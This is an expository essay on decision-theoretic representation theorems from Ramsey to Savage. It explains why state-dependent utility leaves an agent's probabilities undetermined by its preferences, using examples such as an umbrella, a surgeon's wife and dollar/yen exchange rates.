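# Non-uniqueness of the belief–desire split in decision-theoretic representation theorems

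## What do representation theorems claim to recover from preferences?

Decision theorists, who study choice under uncertainty, usually describe an agent using probabilities, which measure how strongly it believes things, and utilities, which measure how much it values them. An observer can't read either directly, but can watch or ask about the agent's preference ranking, which orders the things it can choose between or hope for from worst to best, with ties allowed. A representation theorem is a mathematical result that derives probabilities and utilities from such a ranking. Since the 1920s, philosophers, economists and statisticians have used these theorems to give numerical belief and desire a definite meaning. However, more than one combination of probabilities and utilities may fit the same ranking, and these combinations can imply different beliefs.

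An agent who pays 1 unit to carry an umbrella might think rain is 20% likely and count getting wet as a loss of 10 units, or think rain is 50% likely and count getting wet as a loss of 4. The expected loss, which is the probability of rain times the size of the loss, is 2 units in both cases, so the agent would pay 1 unit either way. Raising the price of the umbrella would not distinguish the two cases, since the agent would stop paying at 2 units in both. We can infer only the product of probability and loss from these choices, and many combinations of the two give the same product.

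Other choices look more promising, such as whether to buy a ticket that costs 1 unit and pays 3 units if it rains. An agent who thinks rain is 20% likely values the ticket at 0.6 units and should refuse it, while one who thinks rain is 50% likely values it at 1.5 units and should buy it. So two agents who make the same choice about the umbrella would choose differently about the ticket, provided that 3 units are worth as much to them in the rain as in the dry. Would a full set of choices, covering everything anyone could offer the agent, fit only one pair of numbers?

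### Existence and uniqueness

To put the question exactly takes a few definitions. A state is a way the world might be that the agent is uncertain about (rain, no rain). An outcome is what the agent ends up with, given its act and the state. A probability function *p* assigns to events numbers from 0 to 1 that add up over exclusive events, and a utility function *u* assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of an act *f* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of the state that would bring it about:

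EU(*f*) = *p*(*s*₁)·*u*(*f*(*s*₁)) + *p*(*s*₂)·*u*(*f*(*s*₂)) + …

For the first umbrella agent, staying dry without an umbrella has utility 0, carrying one has utility −1, and getting wet has utility −10. Leaving the umbrella at home has expected utility 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, and carrying it has expected utility −1.

A representation of a preference ranking is a probability–utility pair for which the agent ranks *f* above *g* exactly when the expected utility of *f* is greater than that of *g*. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) separates two claims that representation theorems usually make about such pairs. The existence claim is that any ranking that obeys certain axioms has a representation. The uniqueness claim describes how much the representations of a single ranking can differ. *Subjective Expected Utility*, Fishburn's review of theories up to 1980, defines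 the probability function as unique if every pair that satisfies a specified kind of representation contains the same one.

The existence of a representation would not by itself tell an observer what the umbrella agent thinks about the weather, because two representations fit its one choice. Inferring beliefs from preferences therefore depends on uniqueness.

### Utility when the probabilities are known

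John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, from their work on game theory in the 1940s, covers the easier case, in which the probabilities are given. It answered the ordinalists, a school of economists who, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts, wanted to give up the idea that utility is a numerical magnitude. If an agent merely ranks outcomes, any numbers that preserve the ranking describe its preferences equally well, so there is no point in averaging them.

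Von Neumann and Morgenstern had the agent rank lotteries as well, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a stated probability for each. Fishburn gives three axioms for this ranking. The ranking must be a consistent order. If the agent prefers lottery *x* to lottery *y*, it must still prefer *x* when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery *z*. And if *y* lies strictly between *x* and *z*, some mixture of *x* and *z* must be better than *y* and another worse, so that no outcome is infinitely good or bad compared with the rest.

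The third axiom makes it possible to derive numerical values from a ranking. We can assign the value 1 to staying dry without an umbrella and 0 to getting wet. We then offer the agent a choice between carrying the umbrella for certain and a lottery that leaves the agent wet with a known probability and otherwise dry without an umbrella, and we vary that probability until the agent is indifferent. The agent who loses 10 by getting wet is indifferent when the chance of getting wet is 10%, so carrying the umbrella has the value 0.9. The agent who loses only 4 is indifferent at 25%, so for that agent carrying the umbrella has the value 0.75.

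The choice of 1 and 0 for the ends of the scale was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number *a* and adding the same constant *b* changes each expected utility in the same way, because the probabilities in a lottery sum to 1, so the ranking of lotteries does not change. This is called a positive affine transformation, and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a familiar example. Other changes alter the ranking of some lotteries. Squaring the first agent's values leaves 1 and 0 alone but turns 0.9 into 0.81, which keeps the order of the three outcomes but makes the umbrella worse than the lottery the agent considers equally good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities are therefore unique up to a positive affine transformation, which can change the zero and the unit but not the ratios between differences in utility. On any permitted scale, getting wet is ten times as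 far below staying dry as carrying the umbrella is.

All this depends on lotteries whose probabilities the agent and the observer both know. The weather in the umbrella example is not such a lottery, and the observer wanted to find out the agent's beliefs about it as well as the agent's desires.

### Ramsey's method

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, had already sketched a way to measure belief and desire together in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He thought that a degree of belief had no precise meaning until someone specified how to measure it. He distrusted measuring it by feeling, since people hold their firmest beliefs with hardly any feeling, and looked instead at how far a person would act on a belief. The established method was to offer bets for money, which he thought was fundamentally sound but inexact, because an extra pound may matter less to someone who already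 has many, some people enjoy or dislike gambling, and the offer of a bet may itself change the person's opinion.

*Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley 2004) reconstructs what Ramsey proposed in place of money. The agent ranks conditional prospects, such as "sun if *P* is true, snow if it is not". Ramsey assumed from the start that the agent values such a prospect at the average of the values of its parts, weighted by the agent's degrees of belief. To separate those degrees of belief from the values, he needed what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth or falsity makes no difference to the agent. For most people, the proposition that there is a dust storm on Mars would qualify. In Bradley's version, *P* is neutral if, for every proposition *Q*, the agent is indifferent between *Q*, *Q* with *P* true, and *Q* with *P* false.

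Suppose the agent prefers sun to snow, yet does not care whether it gets "sun if *P*, snow if not" or "snow if *P*, sun if not". Write *b* for its belief in *P*. Then

*b*·*u*(sun) + (1 − *b*)·*u*(snow) = *b*·*u*(snow) + (1 − *b*)·*u*(sun),

and since the two utilities differ, the equation holds only if *b* = ½. The observer now has something like a fair coin and has obtained it from the agent's preferences alone.

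Using the coin, the observer can build a scale of desire. An outcome that the agent ranks equal to "*A* if *P*, *B* if not" lies halfway between *A* and *B*, and repeated halving makes the scale as fine as needed. The observer can also compare gaps. If the agent ranks "*A* if *P*, *D* if not" above "*B* if *P*, *C* if not", the gap from *B* up to *A* is larger than the gap from *D* up to *C*. Bradley's reconstruction shows that the proof depends on this comparison. Ramsey's axioms ensure that the gaps behave like differences between numbers, and a theorem in the tradition of Otto Hölder then gives a utility function that is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

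Belief comes last. Take any proposition *R*, neutral or not, and find a prospect *Z* that the agent ranks level with "*X* if *R*, *Y* if not". The degree of belief in *R* is

(*u*(*Z*) − *u*(*Y*)) / (*u*(*X*) − *u*(*Y*)).

If *X* has utility 10, *Y* has 0 and *Z* has 2, the agent believes *R* to degree 0.2. A change in the utility scale's zero or unit cancels out of the fraction, so the choice of scale does not affect the beliefs.

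Ramsey published no full proof. For this last step, he assumed that possible worlds of every value exist both with *R* true and with *R* false. Bradley finds this assumption inconsistent with the rest of the framework and replaces it. The existence of neutral propositions is also a strong assumption, and Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, offers a new theorem meant to do without them. Baccelli objects more strongly to the purely behavioural reading, which treats neutrality as nothing more than indifference between swapped bets. That indifference shows even odds only if the prizes have the same value whether *P* is true or false, which the observer has assumed without observing it.

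Richard Jeffrey, whose own theory does not use gambles of this kind, raised a different worry. To take seriously an offer of "sun if the coin lands heads", a person must come to believe that someone can control the weather, so the measurement changes the beliefs it is supposed to measure. Bradley replies for Ramsey that the observer can ask which possibility the person would prefer to be true. This seems a good reply, but it makes the evidence partly introspective, so it no longer consists of observed choices.

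### Savage's theorem

The American statistician Leonard Savage wanted to use choice as the evidence and derive both probability and utility from axioms on preference. *On rereading Savage* (2021) contrasts this aim with the use of money bets, which assumes utility to obtain probability, and with von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach, which assumes probability to obtain utility.

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) builds his theory from states and outcomes, which he calls "consequences". In his example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in the bowl and three options for a sixth, which may be rotten.

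| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | Five-egg omelet |

Each row is an act, which Savage defined as a function that assigns an outcome to every state. A constant act assigns the same outcome to every state. None of the cook's three options is constant, but Savage needed constant acts because he defined preference between two outcomes as preference between the corresponding constant acts. His agent ranks all assignments of outcomes to states, including many that no cook could carry out.

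Several of the postulates on this ranking are intuitively appealing. One requires the ranking to be complete and transitive. Another requires that the agent's preference between two acts not depend on states in which the acts have the same outcome. Savage motivated the latter with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next election, would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and therefore buys it without waiting for the result.

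To find out what a person believes, Savage proposed what he called behavioral interrogation. A man has a brown egg and a white egg, and an observer wants to know which he thinks is more likely to be good. The observer promises him a dollar if he names an egg and it proves good, and will replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens. If he names the brown egg, he thinks it is more likely to be good. Replacing the eggs removes the man's own interest in whether they are rotten, but an observer could not remove his interest in the weather this way. A further postulate requires that the man's choice not depend on the size of the prize, so he must name the same egg for a penny as for a dollar.

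Bets of this sort order events from less to more probable, and dividing the states finely enough turns that order into numerical probabilities. Suppose the agent considers a coin fair, so that it regards all 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses as equally probable. If it would rather stake a prize on rain than on 204 of these sequences, but would rather stake it on 205 of them than on rain, then its probability for rain lies between 204/1,024 and 205/1,024, or about 20%. Savage did not want to assume that such a coin exists, so he used a postulate about dividing up the states that is logically stronger but that he found easier to accept. It implies that there are infinitely many states.

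Once events have numerical probabilities, acts resemble von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, and utility can be derived in much the same way. Ramsey worked in the opposite direction, from a scale of desire to degrees of belief. *The New Palgrave*'s entry *Expected utility and mathematical expectation* gives the usual summary of Savage's result, that the preference ranking determines the probability function uniquely and the utility function up to a positive linear (that is, affine) transformation.

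### A foundation in behaviour

If the summary is right, a person's choices can confirm or refute the claim that they have a 20% belief in rain. That was attractive for several reasons. Savage doubted that asking people directly which event seems more probable had much to do with how they act, and for his purposes a state of mind that showed itself only in talk was irrelevant. Economists had a similar general programme, revealed preference, which ties each unobservable psychological concept to observable patterns of choice. Bayesian statisticians start from a prior, a probability function that describes opinion before the data come in, and critics had always asked where the prior came from. Baccelli describes Savage's theorem as seeming to supply behavioural foundations for subjective probability wherever it appears in science.

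Savage valued the postulates chiefly as a check on his own decisions, much as one uses logic to catch contradictions, and he knew that people often violate them. Measuring an agent's beliefs and desires is a second use, and it requires more of the theorem. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, observe that a cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank teller without being one. Similarly, an agent whose choices fit an expected-utility formula may have reached them in some other way, with different beliefs. Uniqueness does not answer this objection, but measurement requires it, because an observer with several equally good formulas would not know which one to propose as the agent's state of mind.

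So it matters whether the descriptions a theorem allows differ only in their zero and unit. If the first umbrella agent is described with losses of 20 and 2 instead of 10 and 1, its belief in rain is still 20%, and getting wet is still ten times as bad as carrying the umbrella. Only the unit has changed, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can describe the same temperature. But no change of zero or unit turns a 20% belief and a loss of 10 into a 50% belief and a loss of 4. These descriptions differ in how likely the agent thinks rain is and how much it minds getting wet. An observer who picked the wrong one would mispredict the agent as soon as a forecast changed its belief or a warmer coat changed its losses.

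Savage's theorem is usually summarized as recovering a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Meacham and Weisberg note that Jeffrey's theorem does not guarantee a unique probability function. Savage's does, but only among representations that give each outcome the same utility in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* calls that restriction a convention that no choice could refute.

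## Why does Savage's theorem leave the probabilities open?

Savage's uniqueness result requires a state-independent utility function, which gives an outcome the same value in every state. A state-dependent utility function can give an outcome more value in one state than in another, as a raincoat is worth more in the rain. An observer who allows both kinds can fit infinitely many probability functions to any ranking that obeys Savage's postulates.

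Economists routinely use state-dependent utility when they study insurance. In *Optimal Insurance and Generalized Deductibles*, Kenneth Arrow (1973) showed that if utility is state-independent, the best policy brings the buyer's income up to at least a critical level in every state. If money can matter more in some states, such as illness, the best policy instead keeps the value of an extra dollar from rising above a certain level. A buyer can rationally value money more in some states than in others, so an observer can't rule out state-dependent utility by assuming that the agent is rational.

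### The two postulates about states

*The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) gives a modern form of Savage's theorem for acts with finitely many different outcomes. This form derives probabilities and utilities from six postulates, P1 to P6.

The previous section described three of these postulates: the ranking is complete and transitive (P1), states in which two acts agree make no difference to the choice between them (P2), and the states divide finely enough (P6). P5 excludes only an agent who is indifferent between all outcomes. Many readers take P3 and P4 to exclude state-dependent utility.

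According to P3, if an agent prefers getting outcome *x* for certain to getting outcome *y* for certain, it also prefers *x* to *y* in any event that is not null, whatever it gets if the event does not occur. An event is null if the agent never cares what an act would yield in it. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, give an everyday example of a violation. Someone walking in the park may prefer to carry an umbrella if it rains and not to carry one if it is sunny. Whichever this person prefers overall, the preference reverses in one kind of weather.

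P4 requires that an agent who would rather bet on event *F* than on event *G* for one prize make the same choice for every other prize. Savage's man with two eggs, for example, must name the same egg whether the prize is a penny or a dollar.

Karni and Schmeidler use an example from life insurance to show how P4 can fail. A person values money in proportion to its amount in the states where he lives, and in proportion to its square root in the states where he dies, because he is more cautious about what he leaves behind. Let *F* be an event with probability 1/20 among the states where he lives, and *G* an event with probability 1/3 among the states where he dies. A prize of $100 has an expected utility of 100/20 = 5 if he stakes it on *F* and 10/3 ≈ 3.3 if he stakes it on *G*, so he chooses *F*. A prize of $25 has an expected utility of 25/20 = 1.25 on *F* and 5/3 ≈ 1.7 on *G*, so he chooses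 *G*. An observer using Savage's method would conclude from the $100 prize that *F* is more probable than *G*, and from the $25 prize that *G* is more probable than *F*.

In both examples, the agent's choices show that the value of an outcome depends on the state. But some forms of state-dependent utility lead to all the same choices as a state-independent one.

### The reweighting argument

Suppose that *p* and *u* represent an agent's ranking, and that every state has positive probability under *p*. Choose any other probability function *q* that also gives every state a positive probability. Then define a new utility function *v*, which depends on the state as well as the outcome:

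*v*(*x*, *s*) = [*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)] · *u*(*x*)

The contribution of state *s* to the expected utility of an act *f* was *p*(*s*)·*u*(*f*(*s*)). Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*s*) doesn't change it:

*p*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)) = *q*(*s*) · [*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)] · *u*(*f*(*s*)) = *q*(*s*) · *v*(*f*(*s*), *s*)

This holds in every state, so it holds for the sum over states. Every act therefore has the same expected utility under *q* and *v* as under *p* and *u*, so the two pairs rank all acts the same way.

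For example, let the states be rainy and dry, with *p* = (0.5, 0.5) and *q* = (0.8, 0.2). The new utility function multiplies every utility in the rainy state by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and every utility in the dry state by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

| Act | Rain 50%, utilities *u* | Rain 80%, utilities *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Utility 10 if rain, 0 if dry | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 5 |
| Utility 0 if rain, 10 if dry | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 25 = 5 |
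| Utility 4 for certain | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 | 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 |

An agent might be indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize if it stays dry. This could be because it thinks the two equally likely, or because it thinks rain is four times as likely but would get four times as much utility from any prize in dry weather.

The same calculation shows that, in the umbrella example, refusing the ticket that pays 3 units in the rain doesn't establish that the agent thinks rain is 20% likely rather than 50% likely. We can also describe the agent as 50% confident of rain if we multiply its utilities by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 when it rains and by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 when it is dry. Its loss from getting wet then falls from 10 to 4. Carrying the umbrella costs 0.4 in the rain and 1.6 when it is dry, which still averages 1. The ticket's payout is worth 1.2 instead of 3,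 so its expected value is still 0.6 and the agent still refuses it. No further bet would determine which description is correct, because the argument covers every assignment of outcomes to states.

If *n* states have positive probability, *q* consists of *n* positive numbers that must sum to 1, so an observer can choose *n* − 1 of them freely. With only rain and dry, that is one number. Savage's own postulates require infinitely many states, but close variants of his theorem allow finitely many and include the same uniqueness claim. In the infinite case, the observer can choose a whole positive function of the state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* divides the utilities by such a function, multiplies the probabilities by the same function, and rescales the probabilities to total 1.

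Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, concludes that an observer can describe all agents who give every state nonzero probability as having the same uniform probability function, however differently they bet, and attribute every difference between them to their utilities. Baccelli also shows that probabilities and utilities can vary with the act as well as the state, in ways that cancel out. For instance, a manager's effort may raise the chance of a good year for the company but also lower her own utility.

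Several people found the problem independently or nearly so. Baccelli lists work by Jacques Drèze in 1961, letters between Robert Aumann and Savage, and Arrow's research on insurance in the 1970s. The economist Edi Karni and the statisticians and philosophers Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane later made it widely known.

### Why P3 and P4 do not help

P3 and P4 are conditions on the ranking of acts, and that ranking is the same whether we describe it with *p* and *u* or with *q* and *v*. The choice of description therefore doesn't affect whether the ranking satisfies the postulates.

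Multiplying all utilities in the rain by 0.625 doesn't change which of two outcomes is better in the rain, so P3 holds. It shrinks the benefit of every prize in the rain by the same proportion, so an agent that prefers to bet on one event for a large prize will also prefer to bet on it for a small one, and P4 holds too. Neither postulate restricts how large the stakes are in the rain relative to the dry.

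In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) illustrates the limits of the postulates with a surgeon, Mr. Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants to know how likely he thinks she is to survive, and a decision theorist tries to find out by offering him bets. If she lives, his utility for an amount of money *x* is *x*. Baccelli considers four ways her death might change that utility.

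| If she dies, he becomes | Utility of *x* if she dies | His belief that she will live | Postulate violated | Belief inferred by Savage's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious | √*x* | 1/2 | P4 | None |
| Ascetic, preferring less money | −*x* | 2/3 | P3 | None |
| Indifferent to money | Constant | 1/2 | None | 1 |
| Less able to enjoy money | *x*/2 | 1/2 | None | 2/3 |

The cautious husband and the ascetic husband make choices that don't fit Savage's theory, so the decision theorist can tell that something is wrong. The other two husbands obey every postulate, so the decision theorist would report the wrong odds to Mrs. Smith without noticing the error. The husband who would enjoy money half as much after her death prefers to bet on her survival. His bets are the same as those of a man who thinks she has a two in three chance of surviving and would enjoy money equally in either case.

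The husband who would be indifferent to money if his wife died is a more extreme case. He has no reason to stake anything on her death, even though he thinks it as likely as not. Her death is therefore a null event, and Savage's theorem gives every null event probability zero. Baccelli's other example is a political expert who believes that a certain candidate will win, but regards his victory as such a disaster that no payment would matter to her if he won. Judging by her bets, she would seem certain that he will lose. So an observer can even assign positive probability to a state that had none under *p*, by treating all outcomes as equally good in that state. According to Baccelli, the only firm conclusion the ranking supports about the agent's beliefs is that any event that is not null has a probability above zero.

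Hartmann (2020), in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, proved that P3 follows from Savage's other postulates. One of these, P7, is for acts with infinitely many outcomes, and the ascetic husband violates it as well as P3. For acts with finitely many outcomes, Savage's theorem doesn't need P7, and P3 then excludes a case that the remaining postulates allow. Frahm and Hartmann (2023), in their *Erratum to “Savage’s P3 is Redundant”*, corrected the wording of P5 and P6, on which the proof does not depend. The redundancy of P3 makes no difference to the probabilities, since the reweighted pair satisfies all of the postulates.

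### A convention about utility

The uniqueness claim is mathematically correct, but it depends on state-independent utility, which Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls a tacit convention because it does not follow from the axioms. His later *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* explains that even if a person's beliefs are psychological facts with the structure of a probability function, and the person's choices obey all of Savage's axioms, those choices cannot test whether Savage's probabilities are that person's beliefs.

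Adding postulates about the ranking of acts can exclude some agents altogether, but it can't choose between two descriptions of the same agent, because any such postulate is true of both descriptions or of neither. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane make this point when they call the assumption of constant value "ineffable in Savage's language of preference over acts".

A defender of Savage might answer that scientists normally prefer simple theories, and that the state-independent description is the simplest. Baccelli replies in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that simplicity usually helps when a theory needs an assumption that is only approximately true of the data. Here no data could count for or against state-independence, and economists who study insurance do well without it. His reply seems right about belief, although the defender has a point about prediction. Someone who only wants to forecast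 Mr. Smith's bets can use whichever description is easiest, but Mrs. Smith wants to know what he thinks of her chances, and that answer depends on the description chosen.

### Known chances and fair coins

The problem remains even when acts involve known chances, as they do in a theorem that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963. Many textbooks prefer this theorem to Savage's because it is easier to prove. Their framework has finitely many states, and an act gives the agent a lottery ticket with known chances in each state. For example, an act might give a ticket with a 30% chance of a prize if it rains and one with a 60% chance if it is dry.

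Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the value of an act is a sum with one term for each state, and each term is an expected utility calculated from the known chances. Anscombe and Aumann add a dominance condition: if one act yields at least as good a ticket as another in every state, it is at least as good overall. The terms for all non-null states therefore rank tickets in the same order. Two expected-utility functions that rank tickets in the same order can differ only by a positive affine transformation (Wakker and Zank 1999, *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*). So the term for each non-null state *s* is *a*(*s*)·*u* plus a constant, where *u* is the same for all these states and *a*(*s*) is a positive number.

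The theorem rescales the numbers *a*(*s*) to sum to 1 and treats them as probabilities. But a coefficient of 0.5 for rain could equally be a probability of 0.8 times a utility multiplier of 0.625. The observer can use the known chances to measure how much better one prize is than another in the rain, and how much better in the dry, but the chances provide no common unit for comparing a gain in the rain with a gain in the dry.

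Ramsey's method has the same gap. It treats an event *E* as a fair coin because the agent is indifferent between two prospects, one that gives a better outcome if *E* occurs and a worse one if it does not, and one that swaps those outcomes. Baccelli reweights the utilities in this comparison. We can give *E* a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/2 if we multiply utilities by 3/2 when *E* occurs and by 3/4 when it does not. Since 1/3 × 3/2 and 2/3 × 3/4 both equal 1/2, the agent is still indifferent between the two prospects. Any other probability strictly between 0 and 1 would work with suitable multipliers.

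Ramsey meant to rule out such multipliers by requiring that the agent not care whether *E* itself is true. But a choice between bets on *E* doesn't show whether the agent cares about *E*, because the agent can't choose whether *E* is true.

### When no state-independent description exists

The walker in the park and the person buying life insurance pose a separate problem. Their rankings violate P3 or P4, so no state-independent utility function represents them, and Savage's theorem doesn't apply. The question in their case is whether any expected-utility description fits. The agents in the reweighting argument always have a state-independent description, and the question is whether it is the true one. Testing P3 and P4 can detect the first problem, but it can't show whether a state-independent description is true.

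Solving the first problem doesn't solve the second either. Karni and Schmeidler replace P4 with a weaker postulate that applies only within each of several groups of states, such as those where the insured person lives and those where he dies. They prove that a ranking that satisfies the modified postulates still has an expected-utility representation. The ranking determines the probabilities within each group, such as how likely one event is compared with another given that the person lives. It doesn't determine the probability of each group as a whole, so an observer can't tell from these choices how likely the person thinks he is to die.

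Wakker and Zank go further and drop P4. They assume that outcomes are amounts of money and that agents always want more of it. They argue that only the product of probability and utility in each state is meaningful, and they build their theorem from these products without splitting them into probability and utility. The statistician Herman Rubin had reached a similar result in 1987 from axioms weaker than Savage's. Rubin's axioms do not separate a prior probability from the scale of the utilities, but an agent who obeys them should still choose the act with the highest weighted sum of its utilities across states.

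An agent can even learn from evidence without such a separation. Suppose a forecast of rain is three times as likely before a rainy day as before a dry one. An agent who started at 50% moves to 75%, and one who started at 80% moves to about 92%. If the second agent's utilities are multiplied by 0.625 in rain and 2.5 in dry weather, both agents give a gain in rain three times the weight of the same gain in dry weather, so they continue to make the same choices. Karni and Schmeidler observe that, in general, two rival priors lead to different updated probabilities but the same preferences after any non-null event. An observer could use a forecast to distinguish the two descriptions only by knowing from some other source how strongly the agent believed in rain after hearing it.

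## Is there any outcome whose value is the same in every state?

An observer could rule out the reweighting by using a prize that is worth the same to the agent in every state. An agent who would rather win such a prize if it rains than if it stays dry must think rain is more likely. In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that the probabilities inferred from money prizes can depend on the currency, even though money seems to be worth the same in every state, at least when the states have nothing to do with the agent's health or family.

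### Dollars and yen

In their example, an agent is unsure which of three states will occur, in which a dollar is worth 100, 125 or 150 yen. The agent is indifferent between three tickets, each of which pays one dollar in a different state and nothing in the other two. The stakes are small, so within any one state twice as much money is worth twice as much to the agent. An observer who assumes that a dollar has the same value in every state will conclude that the agent gives each rate a probability of 1/3.

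However, a ticket that pays one dollar if the rate is 100 is also a ticket that pays 100 yen if the rate is 100, since the holder can change the money on the spot. So the same agent is indifferent between winning 100 yen at a rate of 100, 125 yen at a rate of 125, and 150 yen at a rate of 150. An observer who assumes that a yen has the same value in every state needs probabilities *q* for which these tickets come out equal:

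100·*q*(100) = 125·*q*(125) = 150·*q*(150)

Since the probabilities must add up to 1, there is only one solution.

| Yen to the dollar | Ticket in dollars | Same ticket in yen | Probability if dollars are constant | Probability if yen are constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.3333 | 0.4054 |
| 125 | 1 | 125 | 0.3333 | 0.3243 |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 0.3333 | 0.2703 |

The observer could ask how many yen the agent would accept today in place of a dollar, with both to be paid once the rate is known, but the two columns give the same answer. If dollars have constant value, a yen will be worth 1/100, 1/125 or 1/150 of a dollar with equal probability. The average is 0.008222 dollars, which makes a dollar worth 121.62 yen. If yen have constant value, a dollar is worth 0.4054 × 100 + 0.3243 × 125 + 0.2703 × 150 = 121.62 yen. The answer changes only if the observer mixes the two descriptions.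 Averaging the three rates with the constant-dollar probabilities of 1/3 gives 125 yen, a price at which the agent would gladly sell dollars.

Suppose the agent in fact thinks the three rates equally likely and values dollars equally in every state. A questioner from Tokyo, who thinks in yen, asks what the agent would pay for a ticket worth 1,000 yen if the rate is 100. The ticket gives a one-third chance of 10 dollars, which is worth 3.33 dollars. A guaranteed yen has an expected value of 0.008222 dollars, so the agent offers 405.4 yen, and the questioner writes down a probability of 40.54%. For the corresponding tickets on the other two rates, the agent offers 324.3 and 270.3 yen.

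These answers are coherent. The three prices add up to 1,000 yen, as they should, because someone who holds all three tickets is certain to receive that amount. The questioner can't devise a set of trades on which the agent is sure to lose, and has no reason to suspect that anything is wrong. But the agent's probability for a rate of 100 is 33%.

Putting both currencies into the same list of outcomes would reveal part of the problem. The agent prefers 125 yen for certain to a dollar for certain, because it values a dollar at only 121.62 yen. If the rate is 150 yen to the dollar, it prefers the dollar. This reversal violates Savage's P3, so the observer learns that the two currencies can't both have the same value in every state. The observer still doesn't know whether either does, or which one. An agent who cares about gold or bread may value neither currency equally across the states, and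 a suitable choice of unit will produce any set of positive probabilities.

### Small worlds

Savage had come across a similar effect. Nobody can consider every detail of the future when making a decision, so people work with what he called a small world, a simplified version of the full "grand world". Each state of a small world lumps together many states of the grand world. Each outcome of a small world is really an act, because what it leads to still depends on matters the small world leaves out. In one of his examples, a man named Jones is deciding whether to buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. Jones could treat these as three certain pleasures, but how much he would enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets his vacation somewhere warm.

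This simplification is harmless only if the small world gives events the same probabilities as the grand world does. Savage found that a small world can satisfy all of his postulates, and so have a unique probability function by his theorem, yet still disagree with the grand world about those probabilities. He called any small world that satisfies the postulates a pseudo-microcosm, and one whose probabilities also agree with the grand world's a "real microcosm". He doubted that anyone would often be misled, but he admitted that he had no workable test for telling when it had happened.

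Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane think that this anomaly is the same thing as state-dependent utility, and their currency example shows why. Suppose that in the grand world the three exchange rates are equally likely and the agent cares about what dollars will buy, while the outcomes in a small world are sums of yen. In the grand world, "1,000 yen" is an act that yields 10 dollars, 8 dollars or 6.67 dollars, depending on the rate. A change in the rate alters the value of every sum of yen in the same proportion, so none of the postulates fails. The small world's probability for each rate is the grand-world probability multiplied by the value of a yen at that rate, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a rate of 100, that gives 0.4054 again.

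Their diagnosis seems right, and it makes Savage's optimism harder to share. We would already need to know the grand-world probabilities to find out whether a small world's outcomes keep their value from state to state. It also isn't clear where the grand world would come from, since a more detailed description could always turn its outcomes into acts too.

### Describing outcomes more fully

Savage advised describing outcomes so completely that the state could not alter their value. Gaifman and Liu discuss one of his examples in *Context-dependent Utilities*. A woman going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racquet, but not both, and she doesn't know whether the picnic will be near water or near a tennis court. Owning a bathing suit is worth more to her near water, so Savage did not want to count it as an outcome. He instead proposed outcomes such as "a refreshing swim with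 friends", or sitting on a shadeless beach with an unused racquet while her friends swim.

This makes the values constant but creates a problem for the acts. Savage's theory compares outcomes by means of constant acts, so it must include an act that gives the woman a refreshing swim in every state, even when the picnic is nowhere near water. Gaifman and Liu find the same problem in Savage's omelet example. A constant act that yields a good six-egg omelet must yield one even when the sixth egg is rotten, although five good eggs and a rotten one can't make a good six-egg omelet.

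Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in a private letter to Savage in January 1971, which Jacques Drèze later published (Aumann 1987, *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*). Aumann's example, on which Baccelli modelled his surgeon, Mr. Smith, is a man who thinks his beloved wife has an even chance of surviving her operation. He would rather win $100 if she lives than if a coin lands heads, because the money would mean little to him without her. Aumann thought that in such a case nothing qualifies as an outcome in Savage's sense, since the value of anything the man might receive depends on whether his wife is alive.

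Savage replied later that month. He agreed that the difficulties were serious. He wrote that he had long known about them in a confused way and would live with them until something better came along. But he defended his constant acts. He was willing to imagine that the wife dies, in the medical sense, and is nonetheless given back to her husband in good health.

This reply is less absurd than it sounds. Suppose the husband can say whether he would rather have his wife's company only if the operation succeeds or only if it fails. His answer shows which result he thinks more likely, because he stands to gain the same thing in both cases. But nobody can offer him this choice, because the second option would require a miracle. An observer would therefore have to rely on what he says he would choose, and Savage had wanted to avoid relying on what people say about their opinions.

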